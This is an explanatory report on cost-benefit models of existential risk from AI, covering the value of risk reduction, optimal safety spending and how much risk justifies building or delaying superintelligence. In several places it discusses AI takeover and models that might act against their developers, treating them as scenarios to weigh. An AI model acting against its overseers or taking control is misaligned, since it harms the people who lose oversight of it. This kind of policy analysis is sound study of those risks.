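The reply also argues that the risk may be much lower than in Thorstad's examples, even if it stays constant. The economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1% a year, or about 10% per century, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high. On Ng's view, removing 0.1 percentage points of risk this century is worth about 0.1v instead of 0.01v. But cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth the same at either rate, because r drops out of the formula.

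### Which assumptions matter most

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (2023) extended the model to cover more patterns of risk and growth. The extended model counts time in years instead of centuries and adds persistence, the number of years a measure keeps the risk down. A law limiting the computing power used for AI might last only until the next government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years.

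The table gives the value of cutting the risk by a ten-thousandth of its level for five years, measured in years of the present world's value. "Fast, then level" describes value that rises quickly, perhaps because of advanced AI, and then reaches a ceiling.

| Pattern of risk | No growth | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Fast, then level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
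| Decaying gradually | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |
| One time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two times of perils | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

The smallest value is equivalent to about four million years of life at today's population. The largest is about 100 million times greater.

Growth and the pattern of risk multiply each other's effects. Without growth, moving from constant risk to a time of perils raises the value of cutting risk 18-fold. With cubic growth, the same move raises it about 160,000-fold, because only a long-lived civilization reaches the centuries in which growth adds much value. Fast growth is an exception because it arrives early enough to make the cut valuable even if the risk never falls.

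A second time of perils lowers the values by only about a fifth. How long a measure's effects last matters more. If the risk follows a time-of-perils pattern, extending the effects from five years to 50 makes the measure worth ten times as much, but extending them from 50 to 500 only slightly more than doubles its value, since most of the danger has passed by then. Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of most measures would last beyond 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else might have taken the same step a few years later.

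The level at which the risk finally settles deserves at least as much attention as any of these. The table assumes 0.01% a year after the time of perils, or about 1% per century. At that rate, humanity has a chance of about 1 in 10⁴³ of lasting another million years. In the formulas for a long future at constant risk, dividing the risk by ten multiplies the future's value by about ten without growth, 100 with linear growth, 1,000 with quadratic growth and 10,000 with cubic growth. Nobody has evidence that could settle whether the risk in the distant future will be 0.01% a year or a thousandth of that. Muñoz Morán also proves that the total stays finite in these scenarios if the risk never falls to zero.

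### A future run by AI

All of these calculations assume that the future is worth nothing after the catastrophe. That may be roughly right for human extinction caused by an asteroid. After an AI takeover, however, AI would be running the world, and what it did might have value. If a future under human control is worth H and a future run by AI is worth A, a takeover destroys H − A.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes possible minds that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. By the impersonal standard, a world full of them could be better than a world full of people. A could then exceed H, in which case the takeover would not be a loss by that standard. The figure of 10³⁸ lives counts simulations on computers, so anyone who relies on it can't dismiss AI minds just because they are digital.

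But the AI systems that take over might not be conscious, in which case their success would benefit nobody. Rethink Priorities notes that it would be hard to check whether they were, since a system trained on human writing could sound conscious without being so. If they were conscious, they might suffer, or fill the universe with other minds that do. Carlsmith gave a 95% chance that humanity's permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

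A moderate credence in a good AI future doesn't change the expected loss much. If there is a 20% chance that A equals H and an 80% chance that A is zero, the expected loss falls by a fifth. It falls tenfold only if the expected value of A is 90% of H.

The person-affecting standard can give the opposite answer. If AI systems killed everyone and then lived happily for billions of years, existing people would still lose everything. A takeover that left people healthy and rich might do them little harm but still be a vast loss by the impersonal standard.

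### A poor future without a catastrophe

H could be smaller than people assume. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that even if humanity survives, it will probably get only a small fraction of what it could have had. *Introducing Better Futures*, from Forethought, the research group that published the essay, treats the value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by how good the future is if humanity survives. MacAskill's own view is roughly that humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one.

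If the chance of survival is exactly 80% and a future in which we survive is worth exactly 10% of the best possible one, removing all risk to survival would gain 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%). Making the future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would gain 72% (80% × 90%). This comparison covers only how much there is to gain, and nobody knows how to do either. Anyone who had assumed that survivors would build the best possible future would also need to divide their estimate of the loss from a catastrophe by ten.

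Whether that correction is right depends on how easily a surviving civilization would reach a near-best future. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* accepts that if many different societies would reach very good futures, then preventing a catastrophe matters more and improving the future matters less.

The future could also have negative value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects to a model in which every factor lies between zero and one, because people could easily produce such a future, for example by carrying factory farming to other planets or by creating conscious digital workers and exploiting them. Suppose there is a 60% chance that humanity's future is worth +100 and a 40% chance that it is worth −100. Extinction would then destroy an expected value of +20, a fifth of what it would destroy if the future were certain to be worth +100. If the chances were reversed, the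 expected value would be −20, and extinction would be an improvement by the impersonal standard. The person-affecting loss would hardly change, because existing people would still lose their remaining 40 years.

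## How much to spend on reducing the risk

To compare protection with its cost, a government needs to express the loss in money. The economist Charles Jones does this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), counting only people already alive. He assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of its income a country should spend each year on making the AI less dangerous.

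### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total that a group of people would pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying that together prevent one death on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, the value is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay or from their behavior, such as what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they take dangerous jobs for. US agencies use about $10 million, and the Department of Transportation's range for 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million.

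If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than US annual GDP per person, which is roughly $85,000, but the risk is of losing perhaps 40 years of life. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to about 6% of GDP a year. One weakness is that the $10 million figure comes from studies that usually measure risks of around 1 in 10,000, and people may not pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times as large.

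### Jones's condition for the best spending

In Jones's model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of T years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Those who survive have the rest of their lives ahead of them, worth V. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, and β discounts the future. An extra dollar for safety costs u′(c), the satisfaction that the dollar would otherwise have bought. It gains −δ′(x)βV, the resulting fall in risk times the value of the life ahead. At the best level of spending, the two are equal:

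u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives a condition for s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. For a cautious estimate, Jones takes a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, which means that a 10% larger safety budget would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.999%. The right-hand side is then

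0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so the best share is about 1.8% of GDP.

### The calibrated results

The effectiveness of spending changes as spending grows, so Jones also solves the model with a specific curve for how the risk falls with spending. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

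| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
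| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Halving the risk has the same effect on spending as halving the value of life, because the model multiplies the two together. The best budget is lower both when spending is very effective, because less money is needed, and when it is very ineffective, because it achieves too little to be worthwhile.

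Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a risk from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the range of risks was widened to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

The best spending is zero when even the first dollar buys too little safety. This happens roughly when the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, times the number of years, times the value of removing all the removable risk (in years of income), is less than 1. In the baseline case, this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so dividing any one factor by five brings the best spending to zero. The best spending falls steeply, from 7.2% of GDP a year if a year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk to zero if it removes 15%.

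### A problem with the baseline

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even removing the whole 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

The discrepancy arises because the equation compares the value of a remaining lifetime with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years. Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The cautious estimate falls from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year for the United States. Every row in the table drops to zero except the last, which falls to about 2.7%, and most of the simulated cases also drop to zero.

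Large budgets can still be right if the risk is higher. In the corrected model, optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and 15.8% at a 10% risk. But "at least 1% of GDP" no longer follows from a 1% risk and Jones's baseline assumptions about effectiveness.

### What the money would achieve

Those assumptions are the least certain part of the calculation, and they are very pessimistic. At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so $1 billion is well spent if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP (about $31 trillion) lowers it by a quarter of a percentage point, an average of one in 12 million per $1 billion.

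Shulman and Thornley are about 30 times more optimistic. They propose that the US government spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. Most of the money would go to defenses against pandemics, such as vaccines and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, and up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. They expect the whole package to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is one in 400,000 per billion dollars.

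The argument is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so the cut in risk would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At a low value of $7 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years, which is well above the cost. Under less cautious assumptions (a cut of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

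If safety spending in Jones's model were as effective as Shulman and Thornley assume, the best budget for a 1% risk would rise from zero to about 1.3% of GDP a year, even counting all ten years of costs. Jones's main recommendation therefore still holds if spending is much more effective than his baseline assumes.

Nobody has good evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth. Shulman and Thornley call their figure of 0.1 points plausible but say their chapter lacks the room to defend it fully. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption a year, even if the risk is as low as Yann LeCun thinks. That result assumes the payments eliminate the risk, so it gives an upper limit on what society should pay for measures that work perfectly.

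Each part of a package also needs its own justification. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI pays for itself if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but success in preventing pandemics would not be evidence that AI safety research can achieve it.

### Future generations

Jones's conclusions do not require placing any value on people who do not yet exist, and neither do Shulman and Thornley's. About 80% of the years of American life in the $646 billion estimate belong to people alive today. Jones adds future people by increasing V. Adding one future generation as large as the present one, with each life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, triples V.

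If V were a trillion times as large, as the figures for settling a supercluster might suggest, Jones's model would have people give up more than 99.9% of their income. Shulman and Thornley object that no democratic government could keep up a policy that demanded such sacrifices. They want people who care about the distant future to ask governments only for policies that cost-benefit analysis supports and for projects, such as refuges, that voters are willing to fund for the sake of later generations. They expect this to reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy that put future generations first would.

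### Comparisons with Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones supports his high spending estimates by pointing out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If that was reasonable, a 1% risk from AI seems to justify giving up at least as much. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

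The comparison with Covid-19 has other weaknesses. About 1.3 million Americans died despite the precautions. The lost GDP was the cost of preventing further deaths, which the comparison does not count. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, also observes that people who stayed at home were mainly protecting themselves, whereas a country that prevents extinction protects everyone and keeps only a small part of the benefit. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that the deaths from Covid-19 and the cost of preventing them were fairly concrete, while it is much less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. He suggests climate change as another comparison, on which the United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

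Chevalier prefers to compare AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimates that about $3 billion of US spending lowered the ten-year risk to each American by 1.2 in 100,000, or roughly $0.75 million per expected life saved. That is a tenth of the value Jones uses for a life ten years from now. At that price, the optimal spending on AI safety in his baseline model is zero, even before any correction for the ten years of cost.

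This is better evidence of what governments will pay than of what they should pay. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense. Chevalier suggests that people may struggle to judge whether spending on such unlikely events is adequate. She also points to free-riding, since every country benefits when another pays. Both problems could be worse for AI because its risk is harder to estimate and its developers could make large profits. She accepts that Jones could still be right about what society ought to spend.

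### Limits on spending well

Even if a large enough reduction in risk would justify spending $310 billion a year, the field might be unable to use that much. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which covers spending up to 2023, put the full cost of a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $600,000 a year. At that rate, $310 billion would pay for more than 500,000 researchers. Donors can provide money faster than universities and companies can train researchers, and experienced mentors are even scarcer. More money can pay for training and computing power, but that takes time, and a sudden large increase in funding would probably support many weak projects. Jones's model leaves out this constraint because it assumes that money has the same effect in the first year as in the tenth.

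The economist Joshua Gans objects that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down drastically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If Gans is right that slowing down is the only known way, the cost of safety includes the income lost to slower progress, which could far exceed any research budget. Lashkari similarly doubts that spending on safety can be separated from the pace of development. But money can also fund research on alignment and on how AI systems work internally, though nobody knows whether that would be enough. Gans also argues that people will have no reason to threaten an AI they profit from, so it will have no reason to kill them. Anyone who accepts this argument can enter a lower risk into Jones's condition.

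### Current spending

Charitable funding for AI safety is growing quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists these amounts, many of them best guesses:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

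With the smaller funders, the totals are roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, including some double counting. DT Next's *Future-proofing* reports an earlier estimate that worldwide spending on existential risk from AI was a little over $100 million in 2024. The estimates cover different things, so they don't give a reliable growth rate.

The 2026 total is about 0.6% of the $310 billion a year that Jones recommends as a minimum, and far below the $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, that he called "straightforward to justify" in a talk in August 2025. The philanthropic figures exclude spending by governments and by the AI companies on their own safety teams. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimates that the companies' investment in safety staff seems negligible compared with what they spend on making AI more powerful.

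A funder can decide whether to add another $1 billion without knowing the best share of GDP to spend. Counting only American lives, the money is worth spending if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one in 3.4 million. Valuing everyone else's life at even a tenth of the US figure lowers that threshold to about one in 11 million. At today's budgets, funders can choose the most promising projects first, so the next billion may do much more good than the average billion in a $310 billion program.

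## What level of risk would justify building advanced AI

Jones's calculation of the best safety budget assumes that companies will build advanced AI. Under the inequality in the first section, they should build it only if the risk is below 1 − N/S, where S is the value of success and N is the value of not building. Published values for this limit range from about 2% to 97%, mostly because of different assumptions about what money and longer lives are worth. The range has little to do with how dangerous AI is.

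### What extra income is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones imagines an AI that people can run for as long as they like. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption then stays constant forever. Jones says the risk figures are made up.

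One more year of use raises consumption by 10%. It also adds a 1% chance of losing everything, and Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six years of consumption ($250,000 against $40,000). The expected loss is therefore 6% of consumption, and people should run the AI. If the risk were 2% a year, the loss would be 12% and they should never switch it on. In general, they should stop when

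value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, they stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. This ratio rises as people get richer because of diminishing marginal utility, which means that an extra dollar adds less to someone's well-being the more they already have. A curvature parameter, γ, describes how fast this benefit shrinks. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

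| Curvature γ | Best years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With γ above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however high income rises. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American life today is 6, the ceiling is 7 if γ is 2 and 6.5 if γ is 3. If γ is 2, infinite income would make life a sixth better, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Jones's model assumes that incomes would grow 2% a year without AI, which lowers the limit to about 7%. Logarithmic utility, where γ is 1, has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in exchange for infinite income. Jones finds that unappealing and prefers the higher values of γ, which many economists also use.

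The ceiling may be too low, however. Someone with unlimited money today can buy medicines and machines that did not exist at any price 1,000 years ago, and AI might invent many more. If those inventions could make life twice as good as it is now, the ceiling would be about 50%.

The acceptable risk also falls as income rises. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and that person would run the AI even at a yearly risk of 2%. For someone who consumes twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption, and even a 1% yearly risk is too high.

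### Why longer lives matter more

Jones's second model replaces the choice of how long to run the AI with a single decision to adopt it or never use it. The whole risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. AI may raise growth, halve the death rate, or both. The table gives the highest acceptable risk. (The column for longer lives alone comes from putting 2% growth into Jones's formula.)

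| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite income | Longer lives alone | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2, doubling life expectancy justifies about five times as much risk as growth of 10% a year. Extra income adds less and less utility as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in this way. Jones writes that extra years of life are "in the same units" as existential risk, because both change how many years people can expect to live.

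The figures near 25% follow from how the model discounts the future. Before AI, the value of future years shrinks by 2% a year, 1% because people may have died and 1% because the model gives later years less weight. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%. This raises the value of a constant stream of good years from 1/0.02 = 50 years to 1/0.015 = 67 years, enough to offset an existential risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or about 25%.

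A risk of 10%, the low end of Dario Amodei's estimated range, is too high in every case where γ is at least 2 and AI brings only income, but it is acceptable in every case where AI doubles life expectancy.

### Houlden's extension

Jones's first model exaggerates the benefit of AI because consumption stops growing when the AI is off. Tom Houlden's 2024 forum post, also titled *The AI Dilemma*, corrects this by adding ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreading the risk over the years of use. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, so the total risk people should accept falls from 31% to 14%. If γ is 2 or 3, they should not switch the AI on at all. Ordinary growth makes much less difference if the AI raises growth to 30%.

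Houlden also modeled a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk. The pause made each later year of use 5% or 10% less risky. It was worthwhile only if γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell by 10%. At best it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In August 2025 Houlden found an error in the code behind a related table of optimal pauses. With the corrected code, pausing is better in cases that the table had missed.

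### Bostrom's launch-or-never model

Bostrom leaves income out and compares years of life, starting from the average of 40 that people alive today have left. If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom assumes, it will produce medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which implies a further life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

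(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. Bostrom likens the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

The general condition allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life in each case. If success raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60 and quality stays the same, the limit is 1 − 40/60 = 33%. The table applies the formula to other cases.

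| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0% | 50% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 80 years | 50% | 75% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% |

The first few decades of extra life raise the limit on acceptable risk the most. Going from 40 years to 80 raises it by 50 percentage points, while going from 80 to 1,400 adds only 47. Even if 1,400 years is an arbitrary figure, the exact choice matters little, because halving it to 700 still leaves a limit of 94%.

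The 80-year row shows a weakness of counting every year equally. This method implies that people should be indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or ends it at once, and Bostrom accepts that few would take that bet. Most of the paper's later models therefore make extra years worth less to people who already expect many.

Impatience affects the highest acceptable risk even more. If people care 3% less about a year of life for each year they have to wait for it, the limit for a 1,400-year life falls from 97% to 44%, because most of the extra years are centuries away. With a 1.5% annual discount, the limit falls to 61%.

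### What the 97% assumes

The high limit depends on the assumption that the alternative is never building superintelligence. Someone who could build it later, when it is safer, should compare launching now with waiting until then. Bostrom drops the assumption after his opening model, and most of the optimal delays he then finds are no more than a few years.

The model also includes no source of longer lives other than superintelligence. An alternative model could include some chance that other medical research, perhaps with help from weaker AI, gives people alive today the same 1,400 years.

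| Chance of the same gain without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 90% | 10% |

Bostrom finds that medical breakthroughs would justify longer delays, but he does not estimate how likely they are. Several readers objected to that omission. A small chance of a breakthrough changes his conclusion little, so the objection is serious only for people who are fairly optimistic about ordinary medicine.

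Another assumption is that only averages count. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected share of people who die, not just the chance that everyone does. One reader pointed out the implication that a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42 if it gave the rest 1,400 years. Jones acknowledges a similar problem. In his model, killing a tenth of the population is exactly as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, and people who think extinction is worse should accept less risk than his tables allow.

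Neither model includes outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of life is good, Bostrom's limit would fall from 97% to 49%. On the other hand, x is the chance that people die, and a misaligned superintelligence might leave many of them alive, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97%.

People also differ in how much they have to lose. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, while someone with 60 years left should accept at most 25%. An average over the whole population hides this conflict between the old and the young. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor also have more reason than others to favor an early launch.

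### The replies to Bostrom

The sharpest disagreement was over leaving out people who do not yet exist. One commenter wrote that an earlier generation using the same reasoning would have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago.

The formula does not justify every long-shot gamble, since a 1% chance of 1,400 years is worth only 14 years, less than the 40 people already have. But the objection does hold against gambles with smaller gains. If ten generations in a row each accepted a 33% risk of extinction to gain 20 years, humanity would have less than a 2% chance of surviving all ten.

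Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this standard is correct, or that it is "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out the consequences of each part separately. This is a reasonable defense of the calculation, but it means that citing the 97% as Bostrom's opinion of how much risk the world should accept would be a mistake.

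Another commenter objected that a count of good years leaves out things that even people alive today want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favors waiting while concern for aging parents favors hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel. He suggested that a superintelligence could explain the world better than anyone can now, and added that most people already use technology they don't understand. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue needs a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write.

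This last wish could change the result, so the commenters argued about how strong it is. One cited falling birth rates, weak climate policy and a survey by Schubert and colleagues as evidence that it is weak. In the survey, people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked plainly. The other side accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said they still care a good deal about whether humanity has a future. Both claims can be true, and even a weak concern for the future can matter if that future is long.

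### Counting future generations

To see how much it can matter, suppose that humanity would have the same future with or without superintelligence, apart from the extra years for people alive today. Extinction would destroy that future as well. If the future amounts to F years at today's population, a launch is worthwhile when

x < 1,360/(1,400 + F)

The 1,360 is the number of years that each living person gains from success.

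| Future generations counted, in years at today's population | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% |
| 1 million | 0.14% |

The row for 10,000 years applies to someone who expects a million-year future but gives future people only 1% of the weight of present people. Their limit is 12%, which is far closer to the impersonal answer than to Bostrom's.

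The impersonal standard can also favor a very long wait. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk and that a century of research would remove it. People alive today can expect 1,120 years of life from an immediate launch but only about 150 if they wait, because most of them would die first. But if humanity has a million years ahead of it, waiting gains an expected 200,000 years and loses at most 100. By the impersonal standard, waiting is easily worthwhile unless something else is likely to destroy humanity in the meantime.

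But counting future people does not always favor caution, because superintelligence might improve their prospects too. If humanity could expect to last only half as long without superintelligence as it would after building it safely, even the person with a million-year view should accept a risk of almost 50% rather than never build it.

Jones finds the same split when he gives the future more weight. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite income without lengthening lives, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Part of that increase comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling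 life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

These high limits again come from comparing building AI now with never building it. If a later, safer AI could give future generations the same long lives, they would lose little from the delay, and the benefits to them would no longer justify a large risk today.

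## When to build: delay, pauses and races

Bostrom's 97% limit leaves out the option of launching later, after more safety research. Developers and governments that can wait have to weigh how much waiting would reduce the risk against what might go wrong in the meantime.

### Risk that builds up over time

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards from successive periods add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability that the catastrophe has happened by the end is

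P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12 and a probability of 11.3%. The two numbers are close when H is small, but the gap widens as H grows. A probability of 75%, for example, requires an H of 1.39.

In a 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk, and Gan (2026) applies the distinction to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. State risk builds up with the time spent in a situation. For example, a model that might act against its developers has more chances to do so the longer it is in use. Step risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far developers advance rather than how fast.

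Suppose an advance in capability carries a step hazard of 0.05, and the models in use in the meantime carry a state hazard of 0.01 a month. If the advance takes five months, the cumulative hazard is 0.10 and the risk is 9.5%. If developers take ten months and learn nothing from the extra time, the cumulative hazard is 0.15 and the risk rises to 13.9%, so a slowdown is usually worthwhile only if it produces safety knowledge.

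### The best moment to launch

Bostrom cites a minimal model of this trade-off that Damon Binder published in 2021. Waiting carries a constant hazard m, launching carries a one-time risk p, and safety research lowers p at a continuous rate k. The only thing that counts is whether humanity gets through a successful launch. If it launches at time t, the chance of that is

W(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t)), where p(t) = p₀e^(−kt)

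The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting slightly longer lowers the launch risk by kp per year. It also exposes the chance of success, 1 − p, to the hazard m, which costs m(1 − p) per year. Waiting pays as long as kp is larger than m(1 − p), so the best moment comes when the two are equal:

p = m/(m + k)

If the starting risk is 50% and k = 20%, the best launch risk depends on m, which in turn depends on whose losses count. The person-affecting standard counts ordinary deaths, so a remaining life expectancy of 40 years gives an m of about 2.5% a year. The best launch risk is then 0.025/0.225 = 11%, which takes 7.5 years of research to reach. The impersonal standard counts only a catastrophe that ends humanity's future. If the background risk of such a catastrophe, now the value of m, is 0.1% a year, the best launch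 risk is 0.5%, which takes 23 years to reach.

| Rate of safety progress k | Launch risk and wait, m = 2.5% | Launch risk and wait, m = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50%, no wait | 4.8%, 118 years |
| 5% | 33%, 8.1 years | 2.0%, 65 years |
| 20% | 11%, 7.5 years | 0.5%, 23 years |
| 50% | 4.8%, 4.7 years | 0.2%, 11 years |
| 100% | 2.4%, 3.0 years | 0.1%, 6.2 years |

The launch condition does not depend on the starting risk p₀. Two people who put today's risk at 50% and 25%, but agree about m and k, should launch at the same level of risk, 3.5 years apart if k is 20%. Disagreements about P(doom) therefore matter less here than disagreements about m, unless someone thinks the risk is already below the launch point. The acceptable risk differs by a factor of 22 between the two values of m.

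The model takes k as given, but k depends on how much research people do and how well they do it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because developers can change the odds by how they train, inspect and hold back their models. If nobody does any of this during a year of waiting, k is zero for that year.

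### Bostrom's delays

Because Bostrom adds up years of life, he also counts the years people live while waiting and the deaths that continue, at a much lower rate, after a successful launch. If m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after, the best launch risk becomes

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

With k = 20%, that is 10.8% instead of 11.1%, so the refinement hardly matters. The table gives some of Bostrom's optimal delays. The rate of progress is the share of the remaining risk that each year of safety work removes.

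| Safety progress per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None | 58 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
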